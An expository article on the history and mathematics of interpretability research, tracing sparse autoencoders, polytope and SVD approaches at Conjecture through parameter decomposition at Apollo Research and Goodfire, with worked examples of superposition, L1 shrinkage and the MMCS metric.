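# From Sparse Autoencoders at Conjecture to Parameter Decomposition at Apollo Research

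## Activations, superposition and the people who worked at both groups

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. A network learns its behaviour from data instead of following steps written by a programmer, and that behaviour is hard to understand from the millions or billions of numbers the network learns. Researchers therefore try to break a network into simpler parts that they can study one at a time. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that the obvious candidates, the neurons, attention heads and layers in the network's design, do not always carry out single interpretable computations.

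One line of work on this problem began at Conjecture, an AI safety company. In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge showed there that a sparse autoencoder could recover features they had planted in artificial data. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that re-expresses another network's internal numbers using few active units. Sharkey and Braun continued this work at Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI systems for deception. They and their colleagues first changed what the autoencoder learned to preserve, and later turned to splitting up the original network's learned parameters. Since 2025, Sharkey and Braun have worked on parameter splitting at Goodfire, which describes itself as a research company that uses interpretability to understand, learn from and design AI systems.

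### Activations in a transformer

A typical layer of a neural network takes in a vector (a list of numbers), multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned vector called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, which are fixed after training. The vector that the layer computes is its activation, which depends on the input. In an interview on the *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms* episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Sharkey compared studying activations to finding the variables in a computation, and studying parameters to finding the computation itself.

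Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. This vector is the start of the residual stream, a running total that the network keeps for each token position. Every transformer layer contains an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both take the residual stream as input and add their output to it. After the last layer, the network uses the residual stream to compute a probability for each possible next token.

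An MLP has two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. The first matrix maps the residual stream to a wider hidden layer, whose entries are called neurons, and the second maps the hidden layer back. In the six-layer language model that the Conjecture team trained for its 2022 experiments, the residual stream had 256 entries and each MLP had 1,024 neurons.

Interpretability would be much easier if each neuron responded to one recognisable property of the input. Some neurons do. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022), a paper from Anthropic and Harvard, mentions neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, where many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

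One reason to look at neurons in the hidden layer of an MLP is that the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately. This makes the entries different from other directions in the same space and may encourage the network to align its features with them. This reason doesn't apply to the residual stream. One could multiply the residual stream by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the weights that follow, and the network would behave exactly as before, even though every entry would hold a different number.

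Elhage and colleagues therefore describe features as directions. If feature *i* has direction **w**ᵢ and is present with strength *x*ᵢ, the activation is the sum *x*₁**w**₁ + *x*₂**w**₂ + … over the features present. In a well-known example from word vectors, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". A polysemantic neuron is then an axis on which several feature directions have a sizeable component. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions of a feature. They wrote with one of these in mind, which defines a feature as a property that would get its own neuron in a sufficiently large network, but they warned against settling on a definition too early.

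### Superposition in two dimensions

A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another. If a network represents more than *n* features as directions in that space, some of the directions must overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

The smallest instructive case has three features in two dimensions, with directions of length 1 set 120 degrees apart: **w**₁ = (1, 0), **w**₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and **w**₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of the activation with a feature's direction estimates how strongly that feature is present. The dot product of any two of these directions is the cosine of 120 degrees, or −0.5, so when only one feature is present, at strength 1, the estimates for the other two are −0.5 instead of 0. A ReLU after the dot product removes this interference by turning negative numbers into zero.

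| Features present | Activation | Estimates before the ReLU | Estimates after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First at 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second at 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| First at 1, second at 0.4 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| All three at 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that appears alone is recovered perfectly. Two features that appear together weaken each other, and a weak feature can vanish beside a strong one. If three appear together at equal strength, they cancel completely.

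How much harm this does depends on how often features coincide. Suppose each of the three features is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the others. Two or more then appear together on about 0.7% of inputs. Giving two features an axis each and dropping the third would lose the third feature on the full 5% of inputs where it appears, so superposition is the better option here. If each feature were present on half of all inputs, two or more would coincide half the time, and superposition would look much worse.

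This depends on the ReLU. Without it, an input with a single feature at strength 1 would leave errors of −0.5 on the other two features, for a total squared error of 0.5. Dropping one of the three features would give a lower average of 0.33, because the squared error would be 1 on the third of these inputs that contain the dropped feature and 0 on the rest. Elhage and colleagues explain that a purely linear model never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

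They also trained small networks to see whether superposition would arise on its own. Each network compressed a vector of features **x** into fewer dimensions and then reconstructed it, using the same matrix *W* for both steps: **x′** = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*W***x** + **b**). With twenty features of decreasing importance and five dimensions, a network trained on dense inputs represented the five most important features and left out the rest. As the inputs became sparser, the networks represented more features, at first as pairs pointing in opposite directions. The trained networks also used the bias **b**. ReLU already removes negative interference, and a slightly negative bias removes small positive interference too.

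With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features settled into regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues measured the fraction of a dimension that each feature occupied by dividing its squared length by the sum of the squared overlaps of all features with its direction. For a triangle this is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds, as expected when three features share two dimensions. The measured fractions clustered at two thirds and at the values for opposite pairs (one half), pentagons (two fifths) and tetrahedra (three quarters).

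Activations in real language models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for a very large number of directions that are nearly at right angles, with overlaps far smaller than 0.5. This makes superposition plausible in these models. However, Elhage and colleagues showed it only in tiny networks with synthetic inputs, and wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

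### Sparse coding, L0 and KL divergence

To study a network that stores features in superposition, a researcher has to solve the reverse problem and find the feature directions from the activations alone. Principal component analysis, the standard tool for finding directions in data, returns at most as many directions as the data has dimensions. For the triangle it would return two, and neither would necessarily be a feature direction.

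Sparse coding avoids this limit. The neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field made the idea prominent in 1996 with a study of natural images. Sparse coding describes each data point as a weighted sum of a few elements from a dictionary, which may contain many more elements than the data has dimensions. With a dictionary that large, the same data point has many descriptions. In the triangle, the three directions add up to zero, so the activation (1, 0) is one unit of **w**₁, but it is also 1.3 units of **w**₁ plus 0.3 units each of **w**₂ and **w**₃.

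We can choose between the descriptions by preferring the sparser one, usually with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. That sum is 1 for the first description, which is correct, and 1.9 for the second. However, this method can select the wrong description if negative coefficients are allowed. When the first two features are both present at strength 1, the correct description has a sum of 2, but minus one unit of **w**₃ gives the same activation with a sum of 1. Allowing only non-negative coefficients rules out the wrong description, so sparse coding recovers both features at full strength, unlike the simple dot products in the table.

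This calculation takes the dictionary as known. With a real network, researchers have to learn the dictionary and the coefficients together from a large collection of activations. A sparse autoencoder is one way to do this. Its hidden units use a ReLU, which keeps the coefficients from going negative.

Two measurements recur in all the work that followed. L0 is the average number of dictionary elements with a nonzero coefficient on an input. For three features that are each present 5% of the time, a perfect dictionary would have an L0 of 0.15. L0 measures sparsity directly, but it changes in whole steps and so provides no useful gradient, which is why training often uses an L1 penalty instead. L0 should be reported with a measure of accuracy, because a dictionary whose elements never activate has the lowest possible L0, zero.

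One way to measure accuracy is to check how much the network's output changes. A language model's output is a probability distribution over next tokens, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. For each token, we take the logarithm of the original probability divided by the new one, weight it by the original probability, and then add up the results. If a model originally gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and an altered version gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.085. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) name KL divergence as a suitable measure for checking whether a language model built from the parts they find still behaves like the original.

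### From Conjecture to Apollo Research and Goodfire

Conjecture formed in March 2022 with three founders and five early employees, according to its *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022). MATS's biography *Lee Sharkey* lists him as a research engineer there. Before the autoencoder experiment, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had already co-written a Conjecture paper on interpretability (Black, Sharkey and colleagues).

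Apollo Research launched at the end of May 2023 to evaluate AI systems for deception, with interpretability as half of its agenda. The launch page (Apollo Research, 2023) mentions a new unsupervised approach alongside continued work on "an existing approach to attack the problem of superposition". *Announcing Apollo Research* (Hobbhahn, beren and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the announcement, lists the starting members. Sharkey led research and strategy, Braun was lead engineer and Lucius Bushnaq was a research scientist. Millidge, who posts as "beren" and had worked with Sharkey and Braun on the 2022 experiment, is also listed, with a note that he left on good terms for another opportunity.

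By August 2023 Bushnaq and Braun were leading the interpretability work, with guidance from Sharkey. Apollo initially withheld all its interpretability research for six months because it was concerned that publishing might speed up AI capabilities. In its first annual report, Apollo Research (2024) conceded that the lack of outside feedback had been a bigger drawback than it expected. In the same report, Apollo traces its research on sparse autoencoders to "some of our members' early work" on them.

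Three other researchers, Jake Mendel, Stefan Heimersheim and Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, joined between the launch and May 2024. They are not on the list of starting members, but first-year posts on the AI Alignment Forum's *Apollo Research (org)* page carry their names, with Heimersheim listed as StefanHex. Mendel had also worked with outside collaborators on a mathematical account of how networks might compute with features in superposition.

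In December 2024, Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) announced that the team was developing a way to decompose parameters directly. The first paper on it, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), came out a month later. Its five authors, Braun, Bushnaq, Heimersheim, Mendel and Sharkey, were all at Apollo. Goldowsky-Dill was not among them, but he was still at Apollo that month. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey with authors from many institutions, lists Apollo as his affiliation.

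The group then split up. In episode 41 of the podcast AXRP, on 3 June 2025, the host introduced Sharkey as a researcher at Goodfire who had recently left Apollo, which puts the move between late January and early June. Sharkey told The Cognitive Revolution that Apollo had decided to focus on evaluations, which left his interpretability team "a bit in the lurch", though everyone agreed that the decision was right. Braun and Bushnaq moved with him. Sharkey had previously introduced two of Goodfire's founders, Tom McGrath and Eric Ho, to each other.

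*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* appeared in June 2025, when Sharkey, Braun and Bushnaq were all at Goodfire, but according to a note on its first page, Bushnaq and Braun did most of their work on it at Apollo. Heimersheim instead worked at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, until February 2026 and then at Google DeepMind, according to the profile *Stefan Heimersheim* on FAR.AI's website. In May 2026 Sharkey, Braun and Bushnaq were still publishing together at Goodfire, while Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) described an agenda devoted to whether and how future AI systems will scheme.

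### Five assumptions of the 2022 work

In the triangle example the features are directions, they rarely coincide, and there are exactly three of them, because whoever sets up the example decides all this in advance. Nobody decides it for a trained language model. To use a sparse autoencoder there as the Conjecture team did, one has to make five assumptions, some of which the same researchers later revised:

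1. A feature is a direction in the space of activations.
2. Only a few of a network's features are active on any one input.
3. The network has a true set of features, which a method can recover or fail to recover.
4. The right test of a dictionary is how well it reproduces activations while using few elements, whatever effect the remaining errors have on the network's output.
5. Researchers can study each layer by itself, without looking at how earlier layers produced its activations or what later layers do with them.

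## Conjecture's earlier accounts of features: polytopes and weight directions

Only months before the autoencoder experiment, researchers at Conjecture were questioning the first of these assumptions, that a feature is a direction. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) argued that directions leave out something important about how a network uses its activations, and proposed regions of activation space as the basic unit instead. Later in 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black went back to directions, but looked for them in a network's weights.

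### How a ReLU network divides its input space

A ReLU neuron is off where its output is zero and on everywhere else. When it is on, its output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant (an affine function). The boundary between on and off is a straight line if there are two inputs and a flat surface if there are more.

Take two neurons that both read an activation with entries *x* and *y*. Neuron A computes ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1), neuron B computes ReLU(*x* − *y*), and the network's output is B minus A. The two boundaries cut the plane into four regions, and the network computes a different affine function in each:

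| Region | Neuron A | Neuron B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y* below 1, *x* below *y* | off | off | 0 |
| *x* + *y* above 1, *x* below *y* | on | off | 1 − *x* − *y* |
| *x* + *y* below 1, *x* above *y* | off | on | *x* − *y* |
| *x* + *y* above 1, *x* above *y* | on | on | 1 − 2*y* |

These flat-sided regions are polytopes, some of which extend to infinity. Each additional neuron adds a boundary, and boundaries from later layers can bend where they meet earlier ones. A network of any depth computes a single affine function within each region. Black and colleagues took this geometry from earlier theoretical work, which they trace to a 2010 paper by Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton.

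They label each region with a "spline code", a list with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each neuron that is off. Two regions that share a boundary differ in only one neuron, so unless that neuron has unusually large weights, the network treats inputs on either side of the boundary similarly. The number of entries that differ between two codes, known as the Hamming distance, is a rough measure of how differently the network treats two inputs. On this account, a feature might be a group of neighbouring polytopes with similar functions.

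### The argument from scaling

If a feature is a direction, the length of the activation along it should measure only how strongly the feature is present. This would hold in a purely linear network, where doubling an activation doubles every output and leaves the highest-scoring class the same. It fails in the two-neuron example. Along the direction (2, 1), the output first rises, from 0.1 at (0.2, 0.1) to 0.2 at (0.4, 0.2). At about (0.67, 0.33) the activation enters the region where both neurons are on, and the output starts to fall, reaching 0 at (1, 0.5) and −1 at (2, 1). If a positive output meant one class and a negative output another, small activations along this direction would be assigned to the first class and large ones to the second.

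Black and colleagues found similar changes in the image classifier InceptionV1. When they scaled up a hidden activation produced by a picture of a cougar, the network classified the picture as a cheetah. They acknowledged that the new class was often related to the old one, as cheetahs are to cougars, which suggests that the direction kept part of its meaning. They also accepted that a network need not behave sensibly on activations far larger than any it normally produces. But they objected that the directions view gives no way to tell where the normal range ends, and they hoped that polytope boundaries would mark it.

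### What the polytope experiments found

Black and colleagues first looked for regions with a single meaning. They collected activations from InceptionV1 and from the MLPs of GPT-2 small, a language model from OpenAI, and grouped nearby ones with a standard clustering algorithm. Most clusters had one recognisable meaning, such as a type of animal in InceptionV1, or DNA strings and particular emotional states in GPT-2. Clustering GPT-2's spline codes also worked, even though the codes record only which neurons are on. One cluster contained decimal points in numbers, and another contained spans of time.

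Meaningful clusters do not strongly favour the polytope account, because a network that represents features as directions would also give similar inputs similar activations, and so should produce such clusters too. A further test on the fourth layer of GPT-2 small could have distinguished the two accounts. Black and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes activations as sums of a limited set of directions, to find 64 directions, and checked which clusters lay along each. If meaning depended heavily on the region, a single direction should have run through clusters with unrelated meanings. Instead, most of the directions had one meaning. They found the same in InceptionV1 and concluded that both networks use directions to some extent.

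In a second set of experiments, Black and colleagues tested whether boundaries are denser between things that the network has to tell apart. For pairs of images, they divided the Hamming distance between the two spline codes by the ordinary distance between the two activations, because images of different classes tend to have activations that are further apart. In the trained InceptionV1, boundary density was lower between images of the same class than between images of different classes. The difference was small but statistically significant (p < 10⁻⁴⁵). It was larger in later layers and did not appear in an untrained network.

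The third prediction was about scaling activations. If boundaries mark the range in which a direction keeps its meaning, the predicted class should change where a scaled activation crosses many of them. Black and colleagues found a dense shell of boundaries about halfway between the activation and the origin, in every direction they tried, including random ones. Scaling an activation up took it across fewer and fewer boundaries, yet the predicted class still changed many times. They concluded that boundaries mark only the inner limit of the range. This is a serious problem for the account, because class changes under scaling up were the original reason for looking at polytopes. The same thing can happen in the two-neuron example, where the output changes sign at (1, 0.5), well after the last boundary, because an affine function can change sign without any neuron switching on or off.

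### Too many regions, and no parts

With *N* neurons there are 2ᴺ possible spline codes. For the 1,024 neurons in one MLP of Conjecture's six-layer language model, this number has 309 digits. Not every code corresponds to a real region (three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, not eight), but there are still far too many regions to study one by one. Clustering makes the number manageable, but it puts each input into exactly one group. A photograph of a duck on a sunny day would belong to a single cluster, which would not show that it shares "sunny" with one set of photographs and "duck" with another. Black and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how to use polytopes to break a representation into features that can be understood independently.

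Transformers raise further difficulties. GPT-2 uses a smooth function in place of the ReLU, so its regions have blurred edges, and the paper doesn't explain how attention, which multiplies activations from different positions together, would fit in. Most transformers also rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each block reads it. This makes it hard for a network to store meaning in the length of an activation and should favour directions. When a reader raised this last point, Sharkey agreed but answered that a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful regions. If every boundary passes through the origin, as the line *x* = *y* does in the example, scaling an activation never moves it across one.

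Black and colleagues thought that sparse coding, finding a dictionary with more elements than dimensions, was probably a crucial step towards understanding a network, but not enough on its own. Active features interfere with each other, and each combination produces its own pattern of overlaps, so one often cannot tell which later neurons will switch on without running the network. They noted that clustering is an extreme form of sparse coding in which only one dictionary element may be active at a time, and that allowing several would be better. They suggested learning such a dictionary from spline codes, to account for both direction and scale. The autoencoder experiment that followed used ordinary activations instead.

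Conjecture's interpretability team still had doubts that autumn about treating features as directions. Its *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research*, published on 16 November 2022, lists sparse coding among the possible solutions to superposition, and representations that depend on magnitude among the problems that would remain once superposition was solved. The team worried that researchers who examined only the linear representations of a capable model might wrongly conclude that it was safe.

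### Directions in the weights

Millidge and Black's work on weights relied on the singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way of writing a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

*M* = *s*₁**u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + *s*₂**u**₂**v**₂ᵀ + …

Each piece multiplies the input's component along **v**ᵢ by the singular value *s*ᵢ and gives an output of that size along **u**ᵢ. The **v**ᵢ are all at right angles to one another, and so are the **u**ᵢ. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) triples any vector along (1, 1) and leaves any vector along (1, −1) unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1. A matrix acts most strongly along the directions with the largest singular values, and Millidge and Black guessed that the network uses many of these directions for its features.

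They interpreted each direction using the matrix that converts a language model's final residual stream into a score for every token. Both of an MLP's weight matrices connect to the residual stream, so each has singular vectors with the same number of dimensions as the stream. They multiplied these vectors by the scoring matrix and listed the tokens with the highest scores. This method doesn't require running the model on any text, and it also works for the matrix that determines what an attention head writes from the positions it attends to.

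In GPT-2 medium, many of these lists had an obvious theme. One attention head in a late layer had separate directions for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Another had directions for water, dogs and killing, and one with fire at one end and ice at the other. Random matrices gave lists with no theme. The direction with the largest singular value was usually uninformative and picked out very common words. Davis Brown, who had applied SVD to the image classifier VGG-16, also found the top direction harder to interpret than the rest; it often responded to fur or hair, which many classes share.

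Millidge and Black then labelled 960 directions by hand, 40 from the first matrix of each MLP. They counted a direction as interpretable if about 70–80% of its top tokens fitted one theme, and found that the share of interpretable directions rose steadily with depth. They also had GPT-3 label the top 30 directions of each MLP matrix in three sizes of GPT-2, with a second prompt to check each label. By this measure, about 70–80% of directions were interpretable in all three models, but GPT-3 tended to invent themes for meaningless lists, and the check only partly corrected this. In the hand labels, directions became less interpretable as their singular values shrank, whereas GPT-3's labels showed no such decline. *Small Singular Values Matter*, a later analysis of pretrained transformers, found signs of learned structure among the smallest singular values as well as the largest, so the network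 may use those directions even if they are hard to interpret.

A list of related words does not prove that the network uses the direction. Search engineers have long applied SVD to tables of how often each word occurs in each document, and this also yields directions with recognisable themes, without any network. Millidge and Black's editing experiment is better evidence. They subtracted the "fire" piece from its attention head's matrix and gave the model a prompt that called for the word "fire". The probability of that word fell much more than when they subtracted other pieces, and it rose when they subtracted the "ice" piece. But removing one piece rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, apparently because many layers do similar work. The method also had little success with the matrices that determine where a head attends.

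*Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), a paper on reading features directly from the weights of a particular kind of MLP, cites Millidge and Black for the finding that SVD often yields interpretable directions. Their use of SVD also resembles Apollo's later Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, though no influence is documented. The pieces of an SVD add up exactly to the original matrix, and Braun and colleagues trained their method's components to add up to a network's parameters. On AXRP, Sharkey traced that method to problems with sparse autoencoders and to separate ideas of Bushnaq's.

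### Why SVD cannot undo superposition

Like principal component analysis, SVD gives at most as many components as the matrix has rows or columns, whichever is fewer. Each head in GPT-2 medium works with 64 dimensions, so its matrix yields at most 64 directions, or 128 meanings if both ends of each direction are used. If the network is in superposition, SVD can't find all of its features.

SVD can also get the directions wrong, because the directions it finds are always perpendicular. The matrix whose columns are the triangle's three feature directions has two equal singular values, about 1.22. Any pair of perpendicular directions in the plane therefore gives an equally valid decomposition, so SVD gives no information about where the three features lie.

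When a reader pointed out the limit on how many directions SVD can find, Millidge and Black agreed. They hoped that SVD would still recover a reasonable fraction of the directions, and that where a network packs related features close together, a singular vector might capture their average. They also acknowledged that their method assumed purely linear features, which did not fit the polytope account, and said they were not committed to either view. The team was already trying sparse coding for features in superposition in a parallel project.

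## Conjecture's sparse autoencoder, tested on data with known features

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge published the first results of this sparse coding project in December 2022, in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They wanted a method that, unlike SVD, could find more directions than a space has dimensions. A trained network's true features are unknown, so they first tested the method on artificial activations built from features they had chosen. They also made a first attempt on a small language model, but the results were much less clear.

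### Making artificial activations

Each artificial activation had 256 entries. The team used 512 random directions of length 1 as the true features, twice as many as there were dimensions. Each activation was a weighted sum of five features on average, and each weight was a random number between 0 and 1.

In a real network, some features are probably more common than others, and some tend to occur together. The team imitated both properties in four steps:

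1. Draw 512 correlated numbers from a normal distribution and convert each into a value between 0 and 1, according to where it falls in the distribution.
2. Multiply each value by a factor that shrinks exponentially from the first feature to the last, so that later features are rarer.
3. Rescale the values so that five features are present on average.
4. Use each value as the probability that its feature is present.

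The resulting correlations are weak. A reader pointed out that the procedure correlates only the features' probabilities, and the authors agreed. Once those probabilities are fixed, the presence of one feature gives no information about another. The correlation is strongest when two features' probabilities always rise and fall together. Both probabilities are then multiples of the same random number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average of its square is 1/3, while the square of its average is 1/4, so the two features occur together only a third more often than independent ones would.

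### The autoencoder and its loss

The autoencoder first turns an activation **x** into a list of coefficients, one for each dictionary element:

**c** = ReLU(*W***x** + **b**)

It then multiplies the coefficients by a second matrix *D*, whose columns are the dictionary elements. The result, *D***c**, is its reconstruction of the activation. Training adjusts *W*, **b** and *D* to make this loss as small as possible:

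(1/*h*) ‖**x** − *D***c**‖² + *α* (1/*J*) ‖**c**‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, averaged over the *h* = 256 entries of the activation. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the coefficients divided by the number of dictionary elements *J*, and *α* sets its strength. The loss does not include the true features, so the autoencoder has to find them from the activations alone.

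The team kept every column of *D* at length 1. Without this rule, the autoencoder could double the length of each column and halve each coefficient, which would give the same reconstruction with half the penalty.

The team was slightly surprised that this worked. An autoencoder might reach a low loss with directions that are not the true features. Suppose two perpendicular features are both present at strength 1. Representing them separately gives a penalty of 2, but a single element pointing halfway between them gives a penalty of only 1.41. If the two features nearly always occur together, the autoencoder may reach a lower loss by learning the mixture. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) showed this mixing in autoencoders that had too few active elements, even when the true features were exactly perpendicular.

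Conjecture had some theoretical reasons for optimism. It cited a textbook proof that minimising an L1 penalty can recover sparse combinations of features, although the proof addresses the simpler problem where the dictionary is already known. It also cited 2022 work by Whittington and colleagues, who showed that autoencoders recover true features under certain constraints, including sparsity and non-negative coefficients.

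### Measuring recovery with MMCS

To score a dictionary, the team used the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For *G* true features **f**ᵢ and dictionary elements **d**ⱼ,

MMCS = (1/*G*) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(**f**ᵢ, **d**ⱼ)

For each true feature, we find the most similar dictionary element, then average these similarities across all true features. We need to take the maximum because the autoencoder can learn the features in any order.

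As an example, take the three triangle features from before, and suppose an autoencoder has learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8):

| True feature | Similarity to (1, 0) | Similarity to (0, 1) | Similarity to (−0.6, −0.8) | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | −0.6 | 1 |
| (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.39 | 0.87 |
| (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The MMCS is the average of the last column, 0.95, even though one of the learned directions is 30 degrees away from the feature it matches. High scores are easy to get in two dimensions. In 256 dimensions, a dictionary of 512 random directions would score only about 0.2, so a score near 1 there is good evidence that the autoencoder has found the features.

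Because MMCS is an average, a score of 0.6 could mean that the autoencoder found half the features and missed the rest, or that it approximated all of them. Tom Lieberum, who later worked on sparse autoencoders, asked to see the full distribution of similarities, and the authors agreed that it would be useful. They also acknowledged that redundant copies of a feature don't lower a dictionary's score. Adding meaningless elements can't lower it either.

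One learned direction can also be the best match for two true features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids this by pairing learned and true directions one to one before averaging. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the matching rule affects how many features an autoencoder appears to recover.

MMCS also measures only the dictionary, not whether the encoder uses it correctly. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, examined features that matched a learned direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. In a poorly trained autoencoder, up to 77% of these features had a matching unit that never activated when the feature was present, compared with 9% in a well-trained one.

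### Which settings recovered the features

With 512 dictionary elements, the same as the number of true features, the autoencoder recovered the features when *α* was between about 0.03 and 0.3. If the penalty is too weak, the autoencoder uses many elements at once and can reproduce the activations accurately even though its directions are wrong. If the penalty is too strong, too few elements activate.

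The team then fixed *α* at 0.1 and varied the size of the dictionary. Recovery was almost complete for dictionaries between one and eight times the true size, although the MMCS fell slowly as they grew. This was encouraging because nobody knows how many features a real network has. If extra elements do no harm, researchers can choose a large dictionary.

When the team varied both settings together, it found that larger dictionaries needed larger penalties, so it couldn't tune one setting and then the other.

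An appendix describes an alternative to the L1 penalty, in which the autoencoder reconstructs clean activations from noisy ones. This method also recovered the features, in a simpler data set where all features were equally common and uncorrelated. But the range of suitable noise levels was narrower than the range of suitable penalties, and the MMCS was usually very slightly worse, so the team kept the L1 penalty.

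### Why an L1 penalty gives estimates that are too low

Even with a perfect dictionary, an L1 penalty makes the coefficients too small. A reader gave a simple example in the discussion of the post. Suppose an autoencoder has a single feature and has to reproduce the number 2, with a loss equal to the squared error plus the estimate itself:

(2 − *x*)² + *x*

The correct estimate, *x* = 2, has no error but a penalty of 2. Lowering the estimate to 1.5 adds a squared error of 0.25 and reduces the penalty by 0.5, for a total loss of 1.75. This is the minimum, because the slope of the loss, −2(2 − *x*) + 1, is zero there.

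The estimate would be 0.5 too low for any true value above 0.5. A feature with a true strength of 0.4 would get an estimate of −0.1, which the ReLU would set to zero, so the feature would disappear. An L1 penalty therefore distorts weak features the most.

*Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, a 2024 post from the group Sharkey supervised at MATS, derives this effect for autoencoders in general. Statisticians know the same effect from the lasso, a form of regression with an L1 penalty. The post also reports signs of the effect in Pythia-70m, a small language model, where the reconstructions in every layer except the last were on average less than 90% as long as the original activations. Retraining the dictionary without the penalty, while keeping the encoder fixed, undid about 24% of the harm that the reconstructions did to the model's predictions. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of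 Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) changed the autoencoder so that one part determines which elements are active and another estimates their strengths.

With Conjecture's loss, the estimated strength of a feature that doesn't overlap with others is too low by *αh*/(2*J*). For 512 elements and *α* = 0.1, this is 0.025, which is small compared with the average strength of 0.5. The MMCS would not have revealed a larger error, because it compares directions and ignores the sizes of the coefficients.

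### Sharkey's regret about dividing by dictionary size

The same formula helps explain why larger dictionaries needed larger penalties. A feature of strength *g* disappears when *αh*/(2*J*) reaches *g*, that is, when *α* = 2*Jg*/*h*. Doubling the number of dictionary elements therefore doubles the penalty at which the feature disappears.

Charlie Steiner, a commenter, noticed this pattern in the team's plots. Adding useless elements to a dictionary should not change the point at which the penalty becomes too strong, so he asked whether the team was dividing the loss by the number of dimensions. The team replied that they averaged the penalty over the dictionary elements and had forgotten to say so in the post. At the time they defended this as practical, because it kept the penalty from growing relative to the reconstruction error when they changed the dictionary size.

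Sharkey later called the division "pretty silly of me" in a comment on Conjecture's post. For example, if five features are active with an average strength of 0.5, their coefficients add up to 2.5. Dividing by 512 elements gives a penalty of 0.0049 before multiplying by *α*, but dividing by 4,096 elements gives only 0.0006. The correct description of a data point is therefore penalized an eighth as much in the larger dictionary. If anything, a larger dictionary needs a stronger penalty, because it offers more ways to describe the same data point.

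This also complicates the result on dictionary size. In a dictionary eight times the true size, an *α* of 0.1 puts as much pressure on each coefficient as an *α* of 0.0125 does in a dictionary of the true size. An *α* of 0.0125 is below the range that worked at the true size, so the weakening penalty may have caused part of the slow fall in MMCS. Sharkey recalled that a colleague identified the problem during later work, and that it had made good settings unnecessarily hard to find.

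### Three ways to find good settings without knowing the features

Nobody can calculate the MMCS against the true features of a real network, so the Conjecture team looked for other signs that the penalty and the dictionary size were right. They proposed three, hoping that if one failed on real data, the others might still work.

**Dead units.** A hidden unit is dead if it never activates, and the team counted a unit as dead if it had stayed at zero for the last 500 batches of training data. If the dictionary has no more elements than there are true features, every element is useful and none should die. Any extra elements are redundant, and the penalty pushes their coefficients to zero. A ReLU unit that is zero on every input receives no training signal, so it stays dead. The artificial data mostly followed this pattern, although too strong a penalty also killed units. The largest dictionary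 without dead units had exactly as many elements as there were true features. The strongest penalty at which it had no dead units was 0.177, well within the good range.

**Flat regions of the loss.** Reconstruction error alone can't determine the best penalty, because it can be low even when recovery is poor. But as the team increased *α*, the error stayed roughly constant over a range and then jumped. The L1 term also had a flat region before it fell to zero. Recovery, measured by MMCS, was high where the two regions overlapped. This is probably because an autoencoder that has found the true features can't make its descriptions much sparser without losing accuracy, so a moderate increase in the penalty changes little.

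The team tried to combine both terms in one plot by taking their logarithms, putting them on the same scale and adding them. They found it hard to read the right dictionary size from this plot, and when Steiner criticised it, they agreed that looking at each term separately was better.

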